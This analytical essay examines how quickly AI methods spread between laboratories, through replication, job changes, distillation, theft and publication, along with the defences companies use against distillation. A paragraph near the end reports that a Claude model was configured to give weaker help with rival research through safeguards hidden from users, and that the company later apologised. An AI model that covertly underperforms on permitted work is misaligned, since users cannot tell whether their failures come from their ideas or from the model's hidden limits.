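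Text generated by OpenAI's models very probably contributed something to V3-Base, and DeepSeek may have used it more deliberately. But R1's reasoning is unlikely to have depended on copying o1, because DeepSeek described its procedure in enough detail for others to try it, and it worked for them at a smaller scale. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, but that accusation concerns Claude's outputs rather than OpenAI's and does not settle the dispute over R1.

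### How much the announcement gave away

OpenAI stayed ahead of its rivals for ten months while they had only rumours of the method, and for another two to four months after they had seen o1. This fits the idea that showing that something is possible speeds up replication, particularly when the method is named. Lambert similarly concluded from R1 that new recipes do not normally protect a company for long, because a proof of concept or a leak gets the knowledge out.

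The comparison overstates the effect of the announcement, however, because rivals also had better base models by the end of 2024. DeepSeek released V3 only that December. If OpenAI had described the whole method in November 2023, many laboratories would have had no model strong enough to benefit from it, and they might have seen the same disappointing results DeepSeek got with its small models. Some of the ten-month lead may therefore have come from OpenAI's stronger models rather than from secrecy.

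Nobody can know, either, how soon someone would have found the method without the announcement. STaR, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 suggest that several groups were close to finding it. DeepSeek had the training algorithm and an interest in mathematics seven months before o1 appeared.

Reasoning models were unusually easy to reproduce once rivals knew what to aim for. The central method was simple enough to describe in a paragraph, and most of its parts were in published papers. It improved existing base models, so DeepSeek could get its result with less than two weeks of final training. Researchers could also see quickly whether the training was working, because mathematics and programming provided thousands of problems whose answers a program could check.

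A breakthrough without these advantages could take much longer to copy. If a method changed pretraining, each rival would have to train a new base model to find out whether it had understood the idea. DeepSeek says that reinforcement learning remains difficult for tasks such as writing, where no rule reliably separates good answers from bad ones. A company that found a way to train models on such tasks could announce the result, as OpenAI did with o1, and its rivals might still not know which of the many possible scoring methods to try.

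## How long other breakthroughs took to spread

OpenAI's rivals matched o1 in 130 days, but its method was simple to describe and took little compute to add to an existing model. Other researchers have published their breakthroughs in full, given a few hints or kept them secret, and their rivals have needed anything from a few experiments to thousands of chips to catch up. The resulting lags range from about four months to several years.

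### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings in its May 2020 paper but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier, who studied nine similar models for Rethink Priorities, put the lag at seven months for a better model (DeepMind's Gopher) and 23 months for a copy that other researchers could obtain (Meta's OPT-175B). The copy was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met Cottier's standard for an equally good model. In November 2022, two and a half years after the paper, he was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download without asking permission.

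Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for most developers was compute, followed by engineering skill. He estimated that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of three to 81 times. It also needed people who could keep a large training run efficient and fix it when it went wrong. He thought a team with about $10 million for compute could manage with roughly four people with two years' combined experience of training large language models. A team with $2 million could make hardly any mistakes, and only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware for that.

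Part of Meta's 23-month lag therefore came from waiting for prices to fall. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, largely because newer chips were up to six times more efficient. Meta also needed a core team of only 11 people, while OpenAI had used 25.

Missing details slowed the copiers much less. Cottier estimated that having all of GPT-3's published settings saved a replicator about 8% of the total compute. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months. EleutherAI's attempt at a copy stopped at 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

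Other groups were held up by a lack of money and skill, but DeepMind and Google lacked only the insight that such a large model would be so useful. His ranking of obstacles also depends on OpenAI's decision to publish, which gave the later groups the ideas they needed. The study therefore can't show how long the GPT-3 method would have stayed secret if OpenAI hadn't published it.

### AlphaFold 2

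A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, research groups test their programs for predicting these shapes in a blind assessment called CASP. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in November 2020. DeepMind outlined the system at the CASP conference but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. The same day, a team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a system that approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

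Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they had learned from DeepMind's presentation:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, not from statistics calculated from them.
- It used attention to connect parts of the protein that are far apart along the chain.
- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between amino acids.
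- A further network adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained all these parts together, working back from errors in the final shape.

According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the team did not know the specific architecture, the training techniques or the loss functions (the measures of error that training is meant to reduce). So it tried many ways of connecting the parts. Its first two-track network was already much better than the laboratory's previous system, which had been the best after AlphaFold 2. The team then added a third track for the protein's three-dimensional shape, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout. As the team understood it, AlphaFold 2 worked on the shape only after it had finished processing the other two kinds of information. DeepMind's hints gave the team a direction, but some of the improvement came from the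 team's own idea of adding the third track.

RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on TM-score, which measures how well the predicted shape matches the real one, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%. Ho read these scores off a chart in the paper. He estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2.

Secrecy may explain only part of the ten-point difference. The RoseTTAFold team's chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so the team used pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had reported running several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half for a database search and then about ten minutes on one gaming chip. Baek and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from hardware, from DeepMind's heavier computation or from a better design.

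RoseTTAFold's predictions were still good enough to help researchers work out four protein structures from X-ray data that they had been unable to interpret, even with predictions from the laboratory's older system. An automated version had been running since 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's result, and it beat every other server in a continuous blind test over the following month. The usual figure of seven months therefore includes some time when the system was already working.

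This success came from an unusually well-placed university group. Baker's group had spent years on the problem and was second only to DeepMind at CASP. It could also train on a large public database of known protein structures, so it did not have to reproduce any secret data.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematical proofs are harder to score automatically than the problems used to train R1, since a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both companies published the proofs, but neither explained its training in enough detail for others to repeat it.

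In November, DeepSeek released an open-weight model with the same score. Because there is no simple rule for checking proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) asked mathematicians to grade sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a language model called a verifier to predict the grades. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

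The verifier could give a bad proof the right grade but justify it with mistakes that weren't in the proof. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the mistakes were real. After it added this check to the training, the average quality of the verifier's criticism, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and grades its own work:

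reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

If the proof is worthless, the model gets a reward of 0.24 for accurately identifying its faults and 0 for rating it as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for identifying its mistakes than for hiding them, and a still higher one for fixing them before it finishes. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the human graders with repeated checks by its own models.

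For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Experts grading the results for DeepSeek found that the model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90.

The lag was about four months, but the comparison is imperfect. DeepSeek tested its model after the problems had been public for some time, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's model but not DeepSeek's. On a set of proof problems compiled by DeepMind's team, DeepSeek's model beat Google's gold-medal system on the easier half but not on the harder half. No one outside the companies knows whether the three methods are alike, so DeepSeek may have matched the result with a different method. It may also have started before July.

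Even so, the case suggests that rivals can catch up quickly on tasks without a simple automatic check. Proofs are still easier to check than essays, because mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

### The Muon optimizer

New ideas also move from individuals to large companies. Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and described it in a blog post that December. He drew on mathematical work by Jeremy Bernstein and others, and several volunteers helped with the experiments.

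An optimizer is the procedure that determines how a model's weights change at each training step. Most developers used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon instead treats a layer's weights as a single matrix. The proposed changes to a matrix tend to be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest, and Muon makes them roughly equal in size so that training doesn't neglect the smaller ones.

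Jordan had tested Muon on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it was unclear whether the benefit would last at larger scales. In February 2025, Moonshot AI published a model with 16 billion parameters that it had trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot had to stop the weights from growing too large and adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. It estimated that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW. In July, after making a further change to keep training stable, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

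Muon took about four and a half months to reach a large-scale test and nine months to reach one of the best open-weight models of the time. Jordan had published the code, so nobody had to rediscover the method. Researchers spent the time checking whether it worked at scale and fixing it where it didn't. A twofold gain makes Muon more of a large routine improvement than a breakthrough, though still one a company would want. Closed laboratories could have adopted it just as early without telling anyone.

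### Public-key cryptography

In all these cases, other groups at least knew what someone had achieved. The British inventors of public-key cryptography kept even that secret because they worked for GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he could not find the mathematics to do it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it within a day. His method relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way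 for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can listen to.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in November 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the method now known as RSA, which is essentially the same as Cocks's. Cocks's method had therefore stayed secret for nearly three and a half years before outsiders found it, and Ellis's idea for almost seven. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

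These were independent rediscoveries in the strict sense, and they took much longer than any of the AI replications except perhaps the slower copy of GPT-3. One likely reason is that very few people were looking. Ellis's colleagues had his argument for almost four years before Cocks heard about it, while the MIT group needed about five months after Diffie and Hellman published to find a working system. AI research has far more people and money, so a comparable secret would probably not last as long. GCHQ also made little use of its discovery in those years and, unlike most AI companies, had no product that could reveal it.

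### Comparing the cases

| First result | What others had to work from | Later result | Lag | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with the method | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months | Seeing the value of scale, then training |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with the method | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Affordable compute and skilled engineers |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7.5 months, with lower accuracy | Finding a design that worked |
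| o1, September 2024 | Scores and the general approach | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Finding the recipe and a strong base model |
| Muon, October 2024 | Method and code | Moonshot AI's 16-billion-parameter model, February 2025 | 4.5 months | Testing at scale |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Scores and finished proofs | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | About 4 months | Probably building a reliable way to grade proofs |
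| Cocks's cipher, November 1973 | Nothing | RSA, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | Having the idea |

More disclosure did not reliably lead to faster copying. OpenAI explained GPT-3 in detail, yet it took almost two years for a copy to become available. DeepSeek matched the score of OpenAI's Olympiad model in four months, though OpenAI had explained almost nothing about it. The obstacles to copying GPT-3 may have been compute and skill, which publishing the method did not provide. By 2025, DeepSeek had a strong base model, its own training algorithm and staff who had already built R1.

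When a breakthrough happens may affect how fast it spreads as much as the method itself does. The three shortest lags all date from 2024 and 2025, when many more companies were training large models than in 2020. A secret GPT-3 in 2020 might have gone unmatched for longer than a fully secret method in 2025, simply because few rivals could have acted on a leak. These explanations can't be separated because there are so few cases and DeepSeek was the follower in two of them.

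### How far open-weight models are behind

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

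Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on hacking tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it found that the lag had narrowed to four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute cautions that its results don't apply to other capabilities.

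Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate, dated 16 October 2026, that the successor model GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on hacking. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4's overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates range from three to ten months, depending on the period, models, tests and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up.

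None of these figures shows how long ideas take to spread. A developer can know every method the leaders use and still have a weaker model, because it has fewer chips. Its lag from that cause alone is:

lag in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag even if it learned each new method immediately. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple its effectiveness each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower is about ten months behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI suspects, the follower is seven months behind. Differences in compute alone could therefore account for the whole measured lag.

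Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer gain a capability without learning the method that first produced it. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which was released the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Moonshot may have had better methods, distilled other models, or concentrated on the skills that public benchmarks test, but the scores cannot show which.

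That last possibility could make the measured gap too small, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A company's decision about what to release can also make the gap look too large. Alibaba publishes the weights of many models but keeps its best ones closed, so its methods may be more advanced than those used in its open-weight models.

### Breakthroughs missing from the figures

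Except in the cryptography case, these lags are all counted from when the finder made its result public, so they leave out any lead it had before then. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, which would make DeepMind's lag 11 months instead of seven. DeepMind made AlphaFold 2's CASP predictions in the summer of 2020, months before the results came out. Among reasoning models, R1's lag grows from four months to 14 if it is counted from OpenAI's early version in November 2023 instead of the o1 announcement. The index of open-weight models has the same problem, because closed laboratories don't always release their best systems.

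The end date can also be too late, as it was for Gopher, which makes rivals look slower than they are. RoseTTAFold was running two months before the paper came out. A company that copies a method for internal use may never publish anything.

The larger problem is that successful secrets are missing from the record. Anyone studying the history of cryptography in 1990 would have dated public-key methods to 1976 and found no sign that anyone had discovered them earlier in secret. Such omissions can greatly distort an average. As an invented example, suppose companies make ten discoveries. They announce six, which rivals match after five months, and hide four, which rivals match after 30 months. An outsider would calculate an average lag of five months, when the true average is 15.

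A hidden method doesn't always give one company such a long lead, because several rivals may already be using it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both found the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. But companies are most likely to hide methods that their products don't reveal, and rivals have the fewest clues for rediscovering those. Lags of four to seven months are therefore a reasonable guide for a breakthrough that a company announces or sells, but they probably underestimate how long it could keep one secret if it only used it internally.

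## How methods leave a laboratory and what laboratories do to stop it

Other people can learn a laboratory's method even if the laboratory leaves it out of its papers. Employees take what they know to other companies, rivals train on its models' answers, thieves copy files, and other laboratories publish the same idea. A departing researcher can take any part of a method, including knowledge of what didn't work. A model's answers pass on its skills but reveal much less about how its developer trained it.

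### People who change jobs

Someone who has worked on a new method knows why the team chose it, which variants failed and how large a test has to be before the result means anything. A rival that hires this person gains knowledge it would otherwise have to run its own experiments to get, even if the employee copies no documents.

AI researchers change employers often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The figures don't show how many of those who left knew anything useful to a rival.

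Some researchers leave to start companies, as the founders of Anthropic and SSI did. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023 and released a competitive open-weight model about five months later. Two of the founders had helped build Meta's LLaMA models, so they already knew how to run such a project.

Competition for staff became much more expensive in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Trapit Bansal, whom OpenAI had listed among the main contributors to its reasoning model o1, was one of the researchers who moved. DeepSeek had published its version of the reasoning method five months earlier, so Meta can't have needed him for the central idea. It was presumably paying for his experience and for whatever OpenAI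 had learned since.

Friends at different companies also talk. Most of the laboratory employees Shlegeris knows through safety research tell him only what their employers would accept, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. In conversation, people can easily reveal that something works or explain the core idea in a sentence or two, but it is hard to pass on data mixtures and settings this way.

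Hiring and gossip don't supply everything a follower needs. Ho's essay for Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could get finished recipes from the leaders' former employees, they could skip most of those experiments. Ho also cites an economic study that found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on the same technology raise their research spending by 10%. That is a real benefit, but market value is only a rough measure of what a company has learned.

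### Contracts and divided teams

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all of them since the nineteenth century. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in California than in computer clusters in other states. Californians in other industries did not change employers more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

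British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they consider it reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using paid non-competes of six months or a year for some of its British staff. A year is longer than the four to seven and a half months that rivals needed to match o1 or approach AlphaFold 2, so the new employer may already have the method from another source when the researcher arrives. However, the laboratory has to pay a skilled person who isn't working, and some good candidates will refuse the terms.

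Trading firms also commonly pay departing staff to stay out of the industry, sometimes for up to two years. This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison with these firms, since a laboratory in California can't impose the same delay.

A laboratory can also limit how many people know the method. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had done this with o1, and that employees had to check whether a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared offices. The precautions seem to have kept the method secret until OpenAI announced o1, but not the existence of the project, which rumours about Q* had already revealed.

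The benefit of a smaller group is easy to calculate if each person is equally likely to leak. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, independently of the others:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number who know

The chance is 63% with 100 people and just under 10% with ten. But 100 researchers who talk freely form 4,950 pairs who can exchange ideas, while ten closed teams of ten form only 450. Teams may repeat each other's experiments, and the person who could have solved a problem may never hear about it.

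In practice, the divisions are far from complete. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-informed outsider doesn't. A laboratory could divide its staff more strictly, but it would lose part of the advantage of having so many good researchers in one place.

### What training on a rival's outputs transfers

A rival that can't hire the right people can often buy access to the model they built. DeepSeek showed what such access can provide by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on text generated by its own model, R1, and publishing their scores. Epoch AI compares the models on the AIME, MATH and GPQA. MATH contains competition problems, mostly easier than those on the AIME, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

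| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen trained on R1's text | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Same | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Same | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Same | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest of these Qwen models came within eight points of R1 on the AIME. The smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its AIME score and 47% of its GPQA score. A small model can therefore learn from a strong one how to solve routine problems, but it has much more trouble with hard problems and questions that require a lot of knowledge.

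The training took little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. That is less than 1/3,000 of what it had used to pretrain V3-Base.

These tests cover a narrow range of skills, and Ho doubts that distillation works as well for all skills. He guesses that it can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, but not by the factor of ten that separates many followers from the leaders. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation alone must have saved less than sixfold. Another example is GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from GPT-5. Human voters preferred the full model only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

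Distillation also doesn't give a follower the training procedure that made the teacher model good. Lambert argues that a model needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks. A follower would still have to build the practice tasks and the software to run them, and find the compute. A follower that depends on the teacher's outputs has to collect new ones when the teacher improves.

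### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to use the model's outputs this way. The table converts exchanges into tokens at about 10,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert suggests.

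| Company | Exchanges alleged | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Use of software tools, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower that needed new outputs for each generation would behave this way.

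In the table, MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. DeepSeek's 1.5 billion tokens are well below the 4 billion it used to distil R1, so the campaign is unlikely to explain much of its general ability. But Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Grades from a good grader are more useful than the same amount of ordinary text, because they can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning on tasks where no simple rule can check the answer.

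Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that other firms had seen some of the same activity. Its post doesn't include the records or any response from the accused. Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on such copying, and that the United States should therefore keep its limits on chip exports, which Anthropic had long supported. But the number of exchanges can't establish how much of any company's progress came from them.

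According to TechInformed, Google also reported that month that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI attributed some attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. Similar reports from three companies make it more likely that large-scale copying takes place, although all three compete with the companies they accuse.

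The Chinese government rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to create early training data for its own model. Moonshot releases Kimi's weights, so this differs from using fraudulent accounts, but it shows that American developers learn from Chinese models too.

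### Defences against distillation and what they cost

OpenAI and Anthropic now concentrate on protecting the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which they regard as the most useful training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how useful it is, in which OpenAI trained two copies of the same pretrained model. One copy learned from a stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other learned from the final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that customers normally see.

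After this training, the copy that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better on tests of hacking skill. OpenAI then gave both copies further reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario, the copy with the exact reasoning was then ahead only when both answered with the most compute tested, and the other copy did better with less. OpenAI still takes the results as a reason to protect the reasoning. The results also suggest that a competitor with its own reinforcement learning could get much of the benefit from the parts OpenAI has to show its customers.

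Both companies report that their defences have become much more effective. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had written for an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic said in October 2026 that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before. It also reported that its detection system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. These are the companies' own measurements, and they don't show how much worse the copiers' models have become.

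Even a 90% reduction may leave a large campaign with plenty of data. If someone collected 130 billion tokens, as MiniMax may have done, a 90% reduction would leave 13 billion and a 99% reduction would leave 1.3 billion. DeepSeek distilled R1 with 4 billion. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentages count only reasoning and the 130 billion tokens include whole exchanges. Some copiers also buy conversation records from legitimate customers, according to Tom's Hardware, and a laboratory can't easily distinguish those conversations from others.

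Some evidence now supports Brundage's doubt that a company can resist distillation without making its product less useful. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and that some developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will work.

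A rival can also use a strong model to help with its own research, without distilling it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tried to limit this without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the model's documentation, which said that the safeguards would make Claude less effective at such work and that they "will not be visible to the user". A university researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea was bad or the safeguards had weakened Claude's help. Anthropic apologised after complaints, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the company would instead pass flagged requests openly to an older model.

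Governments have threatened more action than they have taken. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would require the American government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy models this way and to consider sanctions against them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then begun to share information about suspected copying campaigns. In October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, noted that the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist over distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Sanctions could make copying more expensive, but they can't remove what a model has already learned.

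### Theft and the courts

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI company, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would have helped a company build the machines for training a large model, but they did not include a method for training one.

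While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document claiming that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and only had to copy and improve it. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his identity card to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China.

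A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts, more than the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese organisations connected with him.

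This was a strong case, with more than 500 copied files and a record of every upload, but the sentence was short and came more than four years after the first upload. It would be much harder to prosecute someone who had remembered an idea and described it to a new employer.

Two lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI show the same difficulty. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 because it described what the departing employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint. California courts also won't block someone from taking a job merely because they would inevitably use a former employer's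 secrets in it. The employer needs evidence that someone took or used the secrets, and copied files are the easiest evidence to find.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file of weights

Their size alone makes weights easier to protect than methods. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. If a laboratory capped outgoing traffic from the machines that store them at one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost eight days to send them out, and someone might notice in that time. A page explaining how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero takes up about three kilobytes and, at that rate, would get out in a few thousandths of a second.

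RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre. It recommends keeping all copies on a few controlled systems, giving fewer people access to them, and strengthening the software through which other programs use the model. Nevo and colleagues thought that protection against the most capable states would need further research and probably help from governments. Weights are therefore far from safe, but a laboratory knows where they are and can watch who copies them.

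Few of these measures protect ideas. Researchers can do most of their work without downloading the weights, by querying a model that stays on a guarded machine, but they can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. Everyone who works on the method could reveal it, and the laboratory has no record of what they remember.

A long recipe falls in between. R1's data, settings and code would fill many files, and few people could reproduce them from memory. A laboratory could protect those files much as it protects weights. But the most important part may be short enough to explain in conversation, as R1-Zero's procedure was.

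### When another laboratory publishes

Several laboratories often have the same idea, which then stays secret only until one of them discloses it, as DeepMind did with the Chinchilla rule.

As an invented example, suppose five laboratories have the same method, and each has a 20% chance of publishing or leaking it within a year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If one of the five laboratories prevents all leaks and publishes nothing, the chance that the method stays secret rises by only eight percentage points, to 0.8⁴, or 41%. If that laboratory were the only one with the method, the same effort would raise the chance from 80% to 100%. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a laboratory that alone has the method, but a laboratory may not know whether others have it too, as OpenAI reportedly did not with o1.

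Developers behind the leaders have good reasons to publish. Openness helps attract researchers, as Liang Wenfeng argued, and it brought DeepSeek worldwide attention for R1 that it could hardly have bought. Customers who don't want to send their data to a Chinese company can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Outside researchers also find faults and improvements without pay, as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero show for R1's training method.

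One company's openness can also push others to follow. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese developers released open-weight models after R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned its closed approach with ERNIE 4.5.

But the policy can change quickly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called open-source AI "the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model's weights closed and release open versions eventually.

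Leading Chinese companies were still releasing weights in the autumn of 2026. In October, ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that an American government assessment had found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. There is less evidence that these companies still publish their methods in as much detail as DeepSeek did for R1.

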